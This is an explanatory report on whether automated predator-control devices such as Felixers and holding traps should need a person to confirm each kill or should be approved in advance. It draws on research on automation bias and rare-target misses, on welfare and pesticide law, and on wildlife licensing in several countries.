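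A device could close a door instead of firing and hold the animal until a person replied, so a seven-minute delay would not let it escape. The ZIPinn, a trap in development in New Zealand, already closes both entrances when a rat or stoat steps on a plate, then kills the animal with carbon dioxide. With a camera and a radio, the trap could wait for approval before releasing the gas.

A holding device works only if the animal enters it. In the fenced haven at Sturt, staff set cage traps for 210 trap-nights and leg-hold traps for 540, and searched with spotlights on 15 nights, but failed to catch the one cat inside. A Felixer killed it 30 days after they had detected it. One cat proves little, but conservation groups most want recognition software for trap-shy survivors, like the last stoats on Waiheke, and a holding device would give up the open design that animals don't have to enter.

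Holding also makes things worse for every target animal in order to spare a few others. At the Felixers' precision, about 27 target animals would wait in a holding device for every non-target that a person released. If 250 animals were caught in a night and each waited ten minutes for an answer, they would spend about 42 hours in traps in total. If each waited 12 hours for someone to arrive, the total would be 3,000 hours.

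Whether a ten-minute wait is a serious harm depends on how the animal would otherwise have died. A working kill trap leaves it unconscious quickly, so any wait adds suffering. Poison is slower. In the Sturt trial, four of the collared cats stopped moving between 1.5 and 7 hours after a Felixer fired at them. A cat held for ten minutes and then killed quickly might suffer less than a poisoned one, though a trapped animal's fear is hard to compare with the effects of 1080.

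New Zealand's welfare tests don't settle the question. According to the Department of Conservation (DOC), the tests judge live traps by the injuries they cause and kill traps by how long the animal takes to become irreversibly unconscious. Measuring injuries misses the terror an uninjured animal can feel during a night in a cage. The welfare case for holding animals is strongest where there are pets nearby. DOC's *Live capture trapping* suggests considering cage traps in such places because people can usually release a non-target animal without unreasonable harm.

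### What the law requires of someone who holds an animal

Section 36 of New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 gives anyone who sets a live-capture trap two options for inspecting it. *Remote monitoring of live capture traps for vertebrates* (2020), guidelines from the Ministry for Primary Industries, reproduces the text. A competent person can inspect the trap manually every day within 12 hours after sunrise, or, if a reliable electronic system promptly reports each capture, someone must inspect it manually within 24 hours after the capture. Either way, someone must remove the animal, care for it properly or kill it without delay. An individual who fails to do so can be fined up to $5,000, and an organization up to $25,000.

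An operator who uses remote alerts can therefore skip the daily round but must still visit each captured animal. Alerts don't always shorten the longest wait that the law allows. If the sun rises at six and an animal is caught at ten in the evening, the daily rule requires a visit by six the next evening, 20 hours later, while the electronic rule allows 24 hours. The electronic rule is stricter for animals caught by day, which could wait almost 36 hours under the daily rule if they entered just after an early inspection, but most of the target animals move at night. A careful operator would go sooner than the law requires, and the guidelines say that remote monitoring should leave animals no worse off than manual inspection.

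The guidelines don't discuss killing or releasing an animal by remote command. It is also unclear whether a trap that holds an animal for a few minutes before killing it counts as one set "for the purpose of capturing alive". If it does, someone would have to visit within a day of every kill, and the device would lose much of the labour saving of a self-resetting trap.

England is stricter about cage traps for wild birds. *Trapping wild birds* (2025), the government's standard licence conditions for that year, required a physical inspection at least every 25 hours and advised two a day. The inspector needed a clear view of the whole trap and its contents, which normally meant standing close enough to touch it. The conditions made no exception for traps with electronic alerts. They also forbade setting a trap if the next inspection would not be possible, for example because of forecast bad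 weather.

English rules for glue traps, which hold rats and mice on an adhesive board, do relax one requirement for traps with alerts. The licence covers a few settings such as aircraft and hospital operating areas. According to Pest Control News' *Key principles of the new licensing regime for use of glue traps*, the licensee must stay on site unless every trap has an alert or other remote monitoring, and must physically inspect each trap every six hours either way. Guidance from 1env adds that someone must respond to a triggered trap within two hours. These shorter limits suit a device that causes more distress, but they would be very hard to meet in a forest.

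Because of these visits, holding animals takes much more work than looking at pictures. If 5,000 devices held 250 animals a night and each visit took 20 minutes, including travel, staff would need 83 hours to make the visits and about two to look at the pictures. Remote killing or release would avoid most of this work if the law allowed it.

Managers must also plan for network failures. MPI recommends treating every trap as sprung unless it reports otherwise, so that a flat battery prompts a visit and no animal is left in the trap. It also recommends having enough trained people to check and clear every trap within the legal time if the whole system fails. On Waiheke, where staff may now take a fortnight to visit 1,800 traps, they would have to visit them all in a day. A system that DOC supports can disable empty cage traps by radio when staff can't reach them, but any animal already inside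 still has to wait for a person.

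## Does the person who confirms a kill catch the machine's mistakes?

Sending a picture to a person for approval protects non-target animals only if the person refuses when the machine is wrong. In the Sturt trial, 12 of the 304 firings hit something other than a cat. Nobody knows how many of those 12 a reviewer would have refused if the Felixers had sent pictures before firing, because there appears to be no published experiment in which people approve or refuse animal kills. The closest evidence comes from decades of psychological research on this kind of checking in cockpits, hospitals and baggage screening.

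### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on it in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simple simulator. They tracked a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that prompted them, and half had only the instruments. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

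In 100 events, the aid failed to give a prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Only the wrong instructions are comparable to a kill request, because a trap that fails to recognize a cat sends no request. A trap that mistakes a bilby for a cat sends one with a photograph that shows the mistake. A reviewer who behaved like these students would refuse about a third of these mistaken requests.

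The students with the aid thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain the result. They also did better overall than the students without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. But the aid alone was right on 88 of the 100 events, so adding a person gained less than one correct response in a hundred. The comparison with the aid alone is more relevant here, because the alternative to confirming each kill is a device that acts alone.

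Professionals make these errors too. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in a related simulation shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough evidence.

Radiologists are a closer match, since they judge pictures. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes 27 radiologists who graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced.

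| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem for identifying animals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated and that its first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, before 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Choosing between neighbouring grades on a cancer scale is also much harder than telling a cat from a kangaroo.

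A study with a real AI product gave a more mixed result. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases, then read them again six weeks later with the AI's marks on the images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the figures published in July 2026. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. But in healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

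A wrongly marked healthy breast is the better parallel to a wrong kill request, so this result gives confirmation some support, but the readers still got most of those cases wrong. Their reading with the AI always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain. The scores shown with the AI's marks may also have reassured them. In one healthy case where the number of readers making a false mark fell from six to two, the scores were only 10% and 35%. A trap that fires at 95% confidence would never send a score that low with its request.

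Who does the checking may matter as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. That favours rangers who know the local animals over hired night staff, though the radiologists in the table showed automation bias despite being experts.

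### Mistakes that seldom come up

A reviewer also has to stay alert through long runs of correct requests. People who are searching or inspecting tend to miss rare items more often than common ones, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up sooner on empty displays when tools were rare.

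Expertise doesn't remove this effect either. In a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers when cancer was as rare as it is in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

About 4% of the requests at Sturt would have been wrong, which may not be rare enough for reviewers to miss many of the errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The chance of a miss seems to depend on how often each particular item appears. A Sturt reviewer would have seen a red kangaroo about once in 38 requests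 but a bilby, which the poison is more likely to harm, only once in 304.

Improving the device makes its remaining mistakes harder for a reviewer to catch because they become rarer. If only one request in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer handling 330 requests a night would see a mistake about every three nights, after approving roughly a thousand cats.

These search experiments may not apply well to kill requests, because the animal is usually the main thing in the photograph and reviewers don't have to search for it. But people also miss rare cases when they only have to label what they are shown. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a larger share of the target cases and raised fewer false alarms when those cases were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the target cases when these made up 10% of the material.

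The two kinds of error are linked. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people usually miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms, because they become more reluctant to report a target and stop looking sooner. A reviewer used to correct requests would therefore let more bilbies die but spare fewer cats by mistake.

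### Is the person better at the task than the device?

Confirmation can make results worse if the reviewer is less accurate than the device. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. It did 0.46 better when the person was the stronger of the two, but 0.54 worse when the AI was.

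In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. When classifying birds from photographs in the same study, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

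The same team found a similar average result with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. That second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the team checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Species-recognition software is also a different kind of AI, so the earlier analysis, especially its bird experiment, is the better guide to traps.

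A person should easily recognize a kangaroo in a photograph, while the older Felixers decide from the beams an animal blocks. The Sturt trial indirectly supports this, since its list of errors depends on people recognizing the animals in the Felixers' photographs afterwards. A reviewer might still have approved some of the wrong requests. The people sorting the photographs had not just been asked to approve killing a cat, and the list omits any mistake whose photograph fooled everyone.

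The evidence on night photographs is mostly about telling individual cats apart. Sparkes and Fleming (2022), in *Observer differences in individual identification of feral cats from camera trap images*, had an expert and a novice try to identify individual cats in 10,465 images from western New South Wales. The two observers gave the same tag to only 43% of the images. The expert identified the cat in 28.1% of events by day but only 19.5% at night, and the novice in 17.9% by day and 11.8% at night.

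Both observers already knew they were looking at cats, so these figures don't measure how often a person would mistake a possum for one. But on these results, even an expert could rarely recognize a neighbour's pet tabby at night unless it wore a visible collar.

### When the person and the software see the same bad picture

A dark or blurred picture makes both the software and the reviewer more likely to be wrong, so they tend to make mistakes on the same animals. People often multiply the two error rates as if the mistakes were independent. If the software is wrong on 3% of animals and the reviewer on 5%, this predicts that both will be wrong on only 0.15%, which is too low when their mistakes overlap.

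Suppose that 1,000 non-target animals pass a camera trap, and 900 of the pictures are clear and 100 are poor. The software mistakes 1% of the animals in clear pictures for targets and 20% of those in poor ones, so it sends a reviewer 29 wrong requests. The reviewer would make the same mistake with 1% of the clear pictures and 40% of the poor ones, or 4.9% of the whole set. Of the 29 wrong requests, 20 come with poor pictures, and the reviewer approves eight of those, so about eight get through. If the reviewer's errors were independent of the software's, only 1.4 would. The reviewer would judge 95% of all the animals correctly but catches only 72% of the software's mistakes. These rates are invented, but any rates that make both the software and the reviewer do worse on the same pictures will give a similar result.

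A second look helps most when the first mistake was a lapse of attention. In *Error-prone states in visual search*, Wolfe and Choi (2025) describe evidence that misses are largely random in a simple search for a letter T among Ls, and that someone who misses a T once is no more likely to miss it in the same display again. A second look helps less when a bad photograph makes a black cat look like a black possum, because the cat will still look like a possum the second time.

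This makes confirmation more promising for the LiDAR Felixers than for a trap that classifies from its camera. Kangaroos in the posture that the LiDAR misclassified are still easy to recognize in a photograph. If the software classifies from the photograph, the reviewer needs better evidence than that photograph, such as a thermal image, a few seconds of video or a picture taken with a better flash.

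### When is the check worth having?

In the Sturt figures, 12 of the 304 requests were wrong and 292 were right, if the fox is counted as a mistake for simplicity. A reviewer who refused half of the wrong requests and 2% of the right ones would prevent six wrong firings and spare about six cats. That is a good trade only if hitting a non-target is worse than letting a cat go.

Let *p* be the share of requests that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong requests that the reviewer refuses, and *v* the share of right requests that the reviewer refuses. For each wrong firing prevented, the reviewer wrongly spares (1 − *p*)*v* / (*pc*) cats. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, confirmation is worth having when one wrong firing is worse than sparing that many cats.

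| Case | Wrong requests out of 304 | Wrong requests refused | Right requests refused | Wrong firings prevented | Cats spared | Cats spared per wrong firing prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 12 | 50% | 2% | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Careful reviewer | 12 | 90% | 1% | 11 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer as compliant as Skitka's students | 12 | 35% | 2% | 4 | 6 | 1.4 |
| The same reviewer with poor night pictures | 12 | 35% | 10% | 4 | 29 | 7 |
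| More accurate device | 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Fenced haven, half of all requests wrong | 152 | 50% | 2% | 76 | 3 | 0.04 |

The value of a reviewer depends at least as much on the device's accuracy as on the reviewer's skill. Even a decent reviewer mostly obstructs the cull when the device is very accurate, but a mediocre one would be well worth having in a place like the Sturt havens.

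Wages are the smaller part of the cost of having a person confirm each kill. Night cover across 5,000 devices would cost roughly AUD2.20 per request, so reviewing 304 requests costs about AUD670. The six spared cats add more, because killing a cat with Felixers cost between AUD274 and AUD597 at Sturt. Together, these costs come to about AUD390 to AUD710 for each wrong firing prevented. That is a lot to pay to spare a red kangaroo a dose that almost certainly won't harm it, but most people would pay it to save a pet dog. The estimate is probably too high, since a spared cat may walk past again the next week, though it goes on hunting in the meantime.

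*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies a similar rule to office work. If checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and an undetected error loses ten hours, checking everything saves time only when the error rate is above 4.5%, assuming the check finds every error. If it finds only half, the threshold is 9%. The paper tested the rule on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked more when told to expect more errors but did not follow the rule. Human reviewers probably wouldn't either, so managers should do this calculation before hiring reviewers.

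### Approvals that take seconds

A reviewer who approves everything prevents nothing and spares nothing. Two disputes outside conservation concern people who allegedly came close to this.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. A computer system flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and the doctors signed off on the denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system exists to speed up payment for routine procedures.

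The second dispute is over Israeli military strikes on people in Gaza. In *"Lavender"* (2024), the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers on a system called Lavender, which marked Palestinians there as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

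If the reports are accurate, speed was only part of the problem, because the reviewers checked only whether the target was male, which doesn't show whether he was a fighter. Twenty seconds is long enough to recognize a kangaroo, but it doesn't help if the reviewer checks only something that can't reveal the mistake. A wildlife reviewer would make the same error by confirming that the picture shows a cat when the doubt is whether the cat is a pet.

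Review times are still worth logging because they can expose the worst cases. At the pace reported for Cigna, a reviewer would get through a night's 330 requests in under seven minutes.

### Can better design fix the check?

Defenders of per-kill confirmation can fairly reply that most of these experiments tested poor checking arrangements. Several changes to those arrangements might help, but the evidence for them is uneven.

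One option is to hide the machine's answer until the person has given their own. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* used this order with people reading X-rays. After participants saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong (9.6 among students). Those losses are much smaller than the gaps among the radiologists who saw a suggestion from the start, but the two studies differ in many other ways, so the order may not be the reason.

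Hiding the software's answer from the reviewer is awkward for a trap, because the reviewer can tell from a request to kill a cat that the software has found one. The system would have to mix in pictures of animals that the device had rejected and prompt the reviewer only to identify the animal in each picture. Adding one rejected picture for every request would double the work to about five and a half hours a night for 5,000 devices at the Sturt rate, which still fits into one person's shift.

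Managers can also plant test images with known answers, such as a bilby presented as a kill request, and have the system tell reviewers at once if they approve one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Detection improved only when they inserted bursts of trials with many targets and gave feedback on them, which also increased false alarms. Adding common targets of other kinds didn't help people find the rare ones. Managers should therefore plant images of bilbies and pets, in bursts, instead of relying on easy images of kangaroos.

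Planted images would be useful even if they didn't improve anyone's performance, because they would show how often a reviewer catches mistakes. If a reviewer refuses 45 of 50 planted mistakes, the true catch rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. A manager could use that figure in the calculation above. Getting the same information from real requests would take years, since the Sturt trial produced only 12 mistakes in 30 months.

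There is less evidence for limiting how fast people answer, and forcing them to slow down was among the attempts that failed. A minimum time per picture would prevent bulk approvals, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone looks at the picture. Letting people take back their last answer seems more useful, since they often realize they have just answered too quickly. A trap that holds the animal could easily wait a few seconds after an approval to allow this.

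Adding a second reviewer did not help in two sets of experiments. Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, and the pairs followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. Wolfe's paired searchers also did no better than people searching alone. But in both cases the partners worked together on one task, and Skitka's co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Two people who answer without seeing each other's answers might do better.

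When several people review a request, the voting rule affects how many mistakes they catch. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, combining several people's labels reduced most errors but not those that more than half of the individuals made. If three reviewers each miss 60% of wrong requests independently, a majority vote misses 65%. Letting any one reviewer stop the kill avoids this problem. In the starting case, two independent reviewers with that power would catch nine of the 12 mistakes instead of six, but would spare nearly 12 cats instead of six, or about two more cats for each additional mistake caught.

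Telling people to check does little. Skitka told one group during training that they must verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to the prompts for half of the participants. Neither measure reduced errors significantly. Teaching people about automation bias did help, reducing the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. Alberdi et al. warn that training is a popular response to over-reliance but does not address all its causes.

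One of those causes is effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomized experiment in which people checked an AI system's labels, participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. Incentives for good performance made no difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the experiment had 2,784 participants and that those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer mistakes. Refusing a kill should therefore take no more clicks than approving one, and an unanswered request should lapse.

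According to the report, people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Reviewers should therefore see some of the device's mistakes in their first week. The mammogram experiment instead began with ten correct suggestions in a row.

A bigger change would be to give the person a different task from the device's. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause. The trapper who waits for the seventh pig already works this way. For cats, the software could identify the species while the reviewer looks for a collar, a child nearby or a ranger's dog. Because the software wasn't built to recognize those things, the reviewer would have less reason to defer to its score.

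## What does an approval given in advance decide, and who gives it?

Under policy-level authorization, nobody looks at a picture before the device fires, so people must decide in advance whatever a reviewer might have considered. A complete authorization specifies the device, software version, target species, threshold, area, period and hours of operation. It also sets out what training operators need, whom they must warn, what they must record and which stop conditions apply. A stop condition is an event or count, fixed in advance, that disarms the device or ends the authorization.

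NRM South's *Feral Cat Control Update* (2023), a public notice about Bruny Island, off Tasmania, covers most of this list. Three camera-equipped Felixers (version V3.2) would run in the Neck Game Reserve from late April to the end of May 2023. Licensed professionals would service the units, with warning signs at the reserve entrances and within 50 metres of each unit. The units would run in camera-only mode for two weeks immediately before being armed. Staff would review the photographs regularly and immediately deactivate any unit that had identified a non-target as a target.

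The notice's stop condition is strict, since a single mistake is enough to trigger it. But "immediately" means immediately after staff review the photographs, so if they did that once a week, a unit could repeat the same mistake for several days. The notice also doesn't specify a threshold or hours of operation.

### Who approves a Felixer?

Approval of a Felixer in Australia starts with its poison, 1080. On 22 February 2023 the national regulator, the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA), registered the Felixer cartridge as a restricted product. The entry in APVMA's *Commonwealth of Australia Gazette* (2023) describes a sealed dose of gel that the device fires automatically "when a target animal is detected", but it gives no details of the sensors or software that detect the animal.

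The states then decide who may use the cartridges. In New South Wales, the Environment Protection Authority's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* sets the conditions. A landholder, a landholder's agent or a worker for one of several public bodies gets cartridges from an Authorised Control Officer, who is normally a public servant trained in pest control and chemicals. The officer must first assess whether that person should use them at that location, and must withhold them if not.

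The user needs the landholder's written consent, a pesticide qualification and a certificate from a Felixer course. They must give 72 hours' notice to everyone who holds land within a kilometre, and repeat it every six months. They must put poison signs at the entrances and every five kilometres along public roads through the area. They must also record where each unit stands and remove the cartridges when the programme ends. An individual who breaks the rules can be fined up to $60,000, and a corporation up to $120,000.

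Victoria restricts Felixers more than New South Wales does. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that the state permits the cartridges only on specified public land, and that a senior manager of that land must apply for a permit each time. A farmer who could use a Felixer in New South Wales therefore could not use one in Victoria.

Western Australia requires evidence from the site itself. The Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group's *Felixer grooming traps* sets out the requirements as they stood in July 2023. An applicant runs the units in camera-only mode for four weeks and sends the results to a risk assessor at the state's conservation department. The department sends a voucher to buy the poison only after it approves the assessment, so an applicant who skips a step has no poison to load.

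| Content of the authorization | New South Wales order | Western Australian requirements | Bruny Island deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target species | As on the national label or permit | Feral cats | Feral cats |
| Software version | Not specified | Not specified | V3.2 |
| Threshold or mode | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Area | Set through the officer's risk assessment | Set through the state's risk assessment | Neck Game Reserve |
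| Hours | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Duration | Dates given to neighbours | Not specified | About five weeks |
| Training | Pesticide qualification and Felixer course | 1080 training and Felixer certificate | Licensed professionals |
| Warnings | Notice to neighbours, and signs | Signs | Signs |
| Camera-only period | Not specified | Four weeks | Two weeks |
| Stop condition for errors | None | None | One non-target identified as a target |

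The New South Wales order stays in force until someone revokes it. Individual permissions under it are shorter, and a landholder can authorize an agent for at most 12 months at a time.

Neither state has a stop condition for errors, but a limit on ammunition partly makes up for this. Western Australia allows only ten cartridges in a Felixer, half its capacity. CISS gives the same limit nationally, with an exception where monthly servicing is impractical. At the average firing rate in the Sturt trial, ten cartridges would last about 150 nights, so the limit would seldom interrupt ordinary control. If a fault made a unit fire at everything that crossed its beams, it would run out of cartridges in under three nights.

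In Western Australia, poisoning a cat with an armed Felixer requires ethical review when the purpose is research, but not when it is routine control. The working group states that managing feral cats does not require animal ethics approval, whereas research, education and off-label uses, such as testing the device on foxes, go to a committee for advice. A trial of eight units there had an ethics committee's approval, a national permit and a 1080 risk assessment, according to a report by the conservation department, DBCA.

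One reason for the difference is that the state has already decided it wants fewer feral cats, and a committee that reconsidered this for every reserve would probably reach the same answer each time. But a committee could also ask whether a site needs poison at all, or how many mistakes are acceptable there. In ordinary use, those questions fall to the risk assessor, who mainly assesses the safe use of 1080.

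### Which rules examine the software?

Most of these conditions resemble the rules for poison bait. Bait can't distinguish between species, so much of the protection has to come from limits on where and when it is laid. PIRSA's *Eradicat DfU South Australia*, the state's directions for a sausage bait containing 1080, bars users from laying it within a kilometre of a home or, without a permit, more than once a year in the same place. In Western Australia, DBCA tells people who bait outside the label conditions, for example in the habitat of the northern quoll, to get a research permit. Place and timing still matter for a Felixer, but its main safeguard is its ability to tell a cat from a quoll, which the rules address much less.

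The NSW EPA order defines a Felixer as the grooming trap that one named company developed and another supplies. This definition covers the older LiDAR units that fired at kangaroos, the newer units with cameras, and any unit running software that the company has yet to write. The order doesn't specify a mode or an acceptable error rate. The parks service itself chose the conservative mode at Sturt. An Authorised Control Officer could impose a similar condition through the risk assessment, but the order doesn't require one.

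CISS goes further in its national guidance, telling users to run a unit in camera-only mode for at least two weeks and not to arm it if it has wrongly identified more than 0.5% of "off-target species" as targets. This loosely worded limit presumably means 0.5% of the animals that pass, because at a site with fewer than 200 species, a mistake about a single species would already exceed it. Under the guidance, users count the errors themselves, whereas in Western Australia someone outside the project sees the results before the poison is released.

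Neither check involves reading the software's code, which seems right, because an assessor learns more from four weeks of photographs of local animals than from the inside of a classifier. But the Western Australian working group lists software and hardware upgrades among the benefits of a Felixer lease, and neither its requirements nor the New South Wales order calls for repeating the camera-only period after an upgrade. A new version will probably recognize cats better overall, but it could do worse on one local species. The photographs that the assessor approved wouldn't show this, because they came from the old version.

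Pesticide law is much stricter about changes to the chemical than about changes to the recognition software. The Gazette that announced the Felixer cartridge also records a formal variation for a sanitiser whose maker wanted different pack sizes, and others for surfactants whose formulations changed. Nothing in the cartridge's entry suggests that new recognition software would need a variation, though it could change which animals the device poisons.

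Training has a similar weakness. The New South Wales order accepts only Thylation's Felixer course, which partly covers reducing the risk to non-target animals. Thylation also leases the units, so a regulator should want another source of advice on how they can fail, even though Thylation knows the device best and is the obvious teacher.

### New Zealand tests how a trap kills

The Multi-trap kills mechanically, so poison rules don't apply to it. The relevant test is the humane-kill test, which follows a guideline from New Zealand's National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee. Class A, the higher grade, broadly requires most test animals to become irreversibly unconscious within 30 seconds, while Class B allows three minutes. Testing is voluntary, but the government can restrict or ban a trap that performs badly.

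A Class A result matters greatly for the possum's welfare, but it doesn't show whether the trap can recognize species, because every animal in the test is a target. A trap could pass with its software set to fire at anything warm. If the testers let the software trigger the trap, they would at least test how well it checks the animal's position, which determines where the blow lands.

Trapping on public conservation land requires separate permission, which mainly concerns the person and the place. New Zealand has added feral cats to its Predator Free 2050 targets, but the Otago Daily Times reports that a hunter, Victor Tindale, spent weeks exchanging emails with his local Department of Conservation office before he could trap them in Fiordland. No form existed, so he adapted one meant for commercial possum trappers. Hunters who fill in an online questionnaire are automatically approved for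 a year-long hunting permit, which arrives by email within minutes. The department plans to put pest-control permits online as well. Tindale welcomes this, but hopes the process will include clear rules on setting traps so that people don't catch kiwi or weka.

California also licenses the person, not the device. Automatic Trap Company's *California Department of Pesticide Regulation Confirms Licensed Pest Control Operators May Use* (2026), a distributor's press release, concerns a self-resetting trap that kills ground squirrels around the clock. A pest-control business with the usual licence and a qualified supervisor needs no further approval to use it. The company's claim that the trap poses "zero risk to children, pets, livestock or wildlife" is bold for a device that can't identify its target, and the licensing rules, as the company describes them, wouldn't require anyone to test that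 claim.

### Licensing people who kill

Governments face the same choice between broad and individual permission when people do the shooting. England's Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 protects all wild birds, including crows and woodpigeons, but allows licences to kill them for purposes such as preventing serious damage to crops. Until April 2019, Natural England, the government's conservation agency, met most of the demand with three general licences. These let landowners and people acting for them kill 16 species without applying, provided they followed the conditions.

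Wild Justice, a newly founded campaign group, threatened to take Natural England to court. The Act allows a licence only if the authority is satisfied that there is no other satisfactory solution. Wild Justice argued that Natural England had never satisfied itself of this and had left the judgement to the shooter. After taking legal advice, the agency withdrew all three licences on 25 April, two days after announcing that it would.

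People who wanted to kill the birds then had to apply for individual licences in the middle of the lambing season, when crows attack newborn lambs. Natural England evidently didn't expect individual licensing to work for long, because it issued a new general licence for carrion crows within about a day and others over the next few weeks. The environment secretary took over the decision in May. In June his department issued three general licences, covering conservation, public health and serious damage, which again let people kill the birds without applying.

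General licences were back within two months, although the episode is sometimes told as a defeat for them. The original approval failed because the agency had not made the judgement the law required of it. Approval of a Felixer would have much the same defect as the English licences if a regulator approved the poison, the control officer assessed the site, and both assumed that someone else had checked the recognition software.

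The comparison is also less close because an English farmer with a general licence still looks at each bird before shooting, and commits an offence by shooting a protected one outside the licence. The general licence removed only the official's decision about each applicant, whereas policy-level authorization of a device also removes a person's decision about each animal.

European Union law is more demanding when the animal itself is protected. In December 2015 Finland's wildlife agency issued two permits for hunters to kill seven wolves, hoping that some legal hunting would make local people more tolerant of wolves and reduce poaching. Tapiola, a conservation association, challenged the permits. In October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice (case C-674/17) allowed such permits in principle, but only if the authority states a clear purpose, has scientific evidence that the killing can achieve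 it, and shows that no satisfactory alternative exists and that the wolf population will not suffer. The hunting must also be selective, limited in number and strictly supervised.

All of this is advance approval, and it is a much better model than the English licences that Wild Justice attacked. The ruling also brings the two forms of authorization closer together. The Court held that, depending on the state of the population, a permit may have to name individual animals rather than just a species or type of animal. An official would then approve a particular death before the hunter set out. A species-recognizing device would struggle to follow such a permit for cats, since the Sturt researchers couldn't tell most of their cats apart. Feral cats have no such protection, and nobody has suggested that each needs a named permit, but a device that worked near lynx or wildcats in Europe could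 face this problem.

### When the remote click is the offence

The law in much of the United States could favor a trap that kills unattended over one that waits for a person's approval. In 2005 a Texas business called Live-Shot offered customers the chance to aim and fire a rifle over the internet at animals on a ranch. Hunters objected as strongly as animal-welfare groups did, and most states have since banned the practice.

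Section 3003 of California's Fish and Game Code bans killing any bird or mammal with a gun "or other device" accessed through an internet connection. Read literally, this might apply to a possum trap that sends a photograph to a person and fires when they approve. It would not cover the squirrel trap in the press release, which has no camera or internet connection. Legislators were thinking of paying hunters, not pest control, so a court might well read the ban more narrowly, but a company planning to sell per-kill confirmation in California would need legal advice first.

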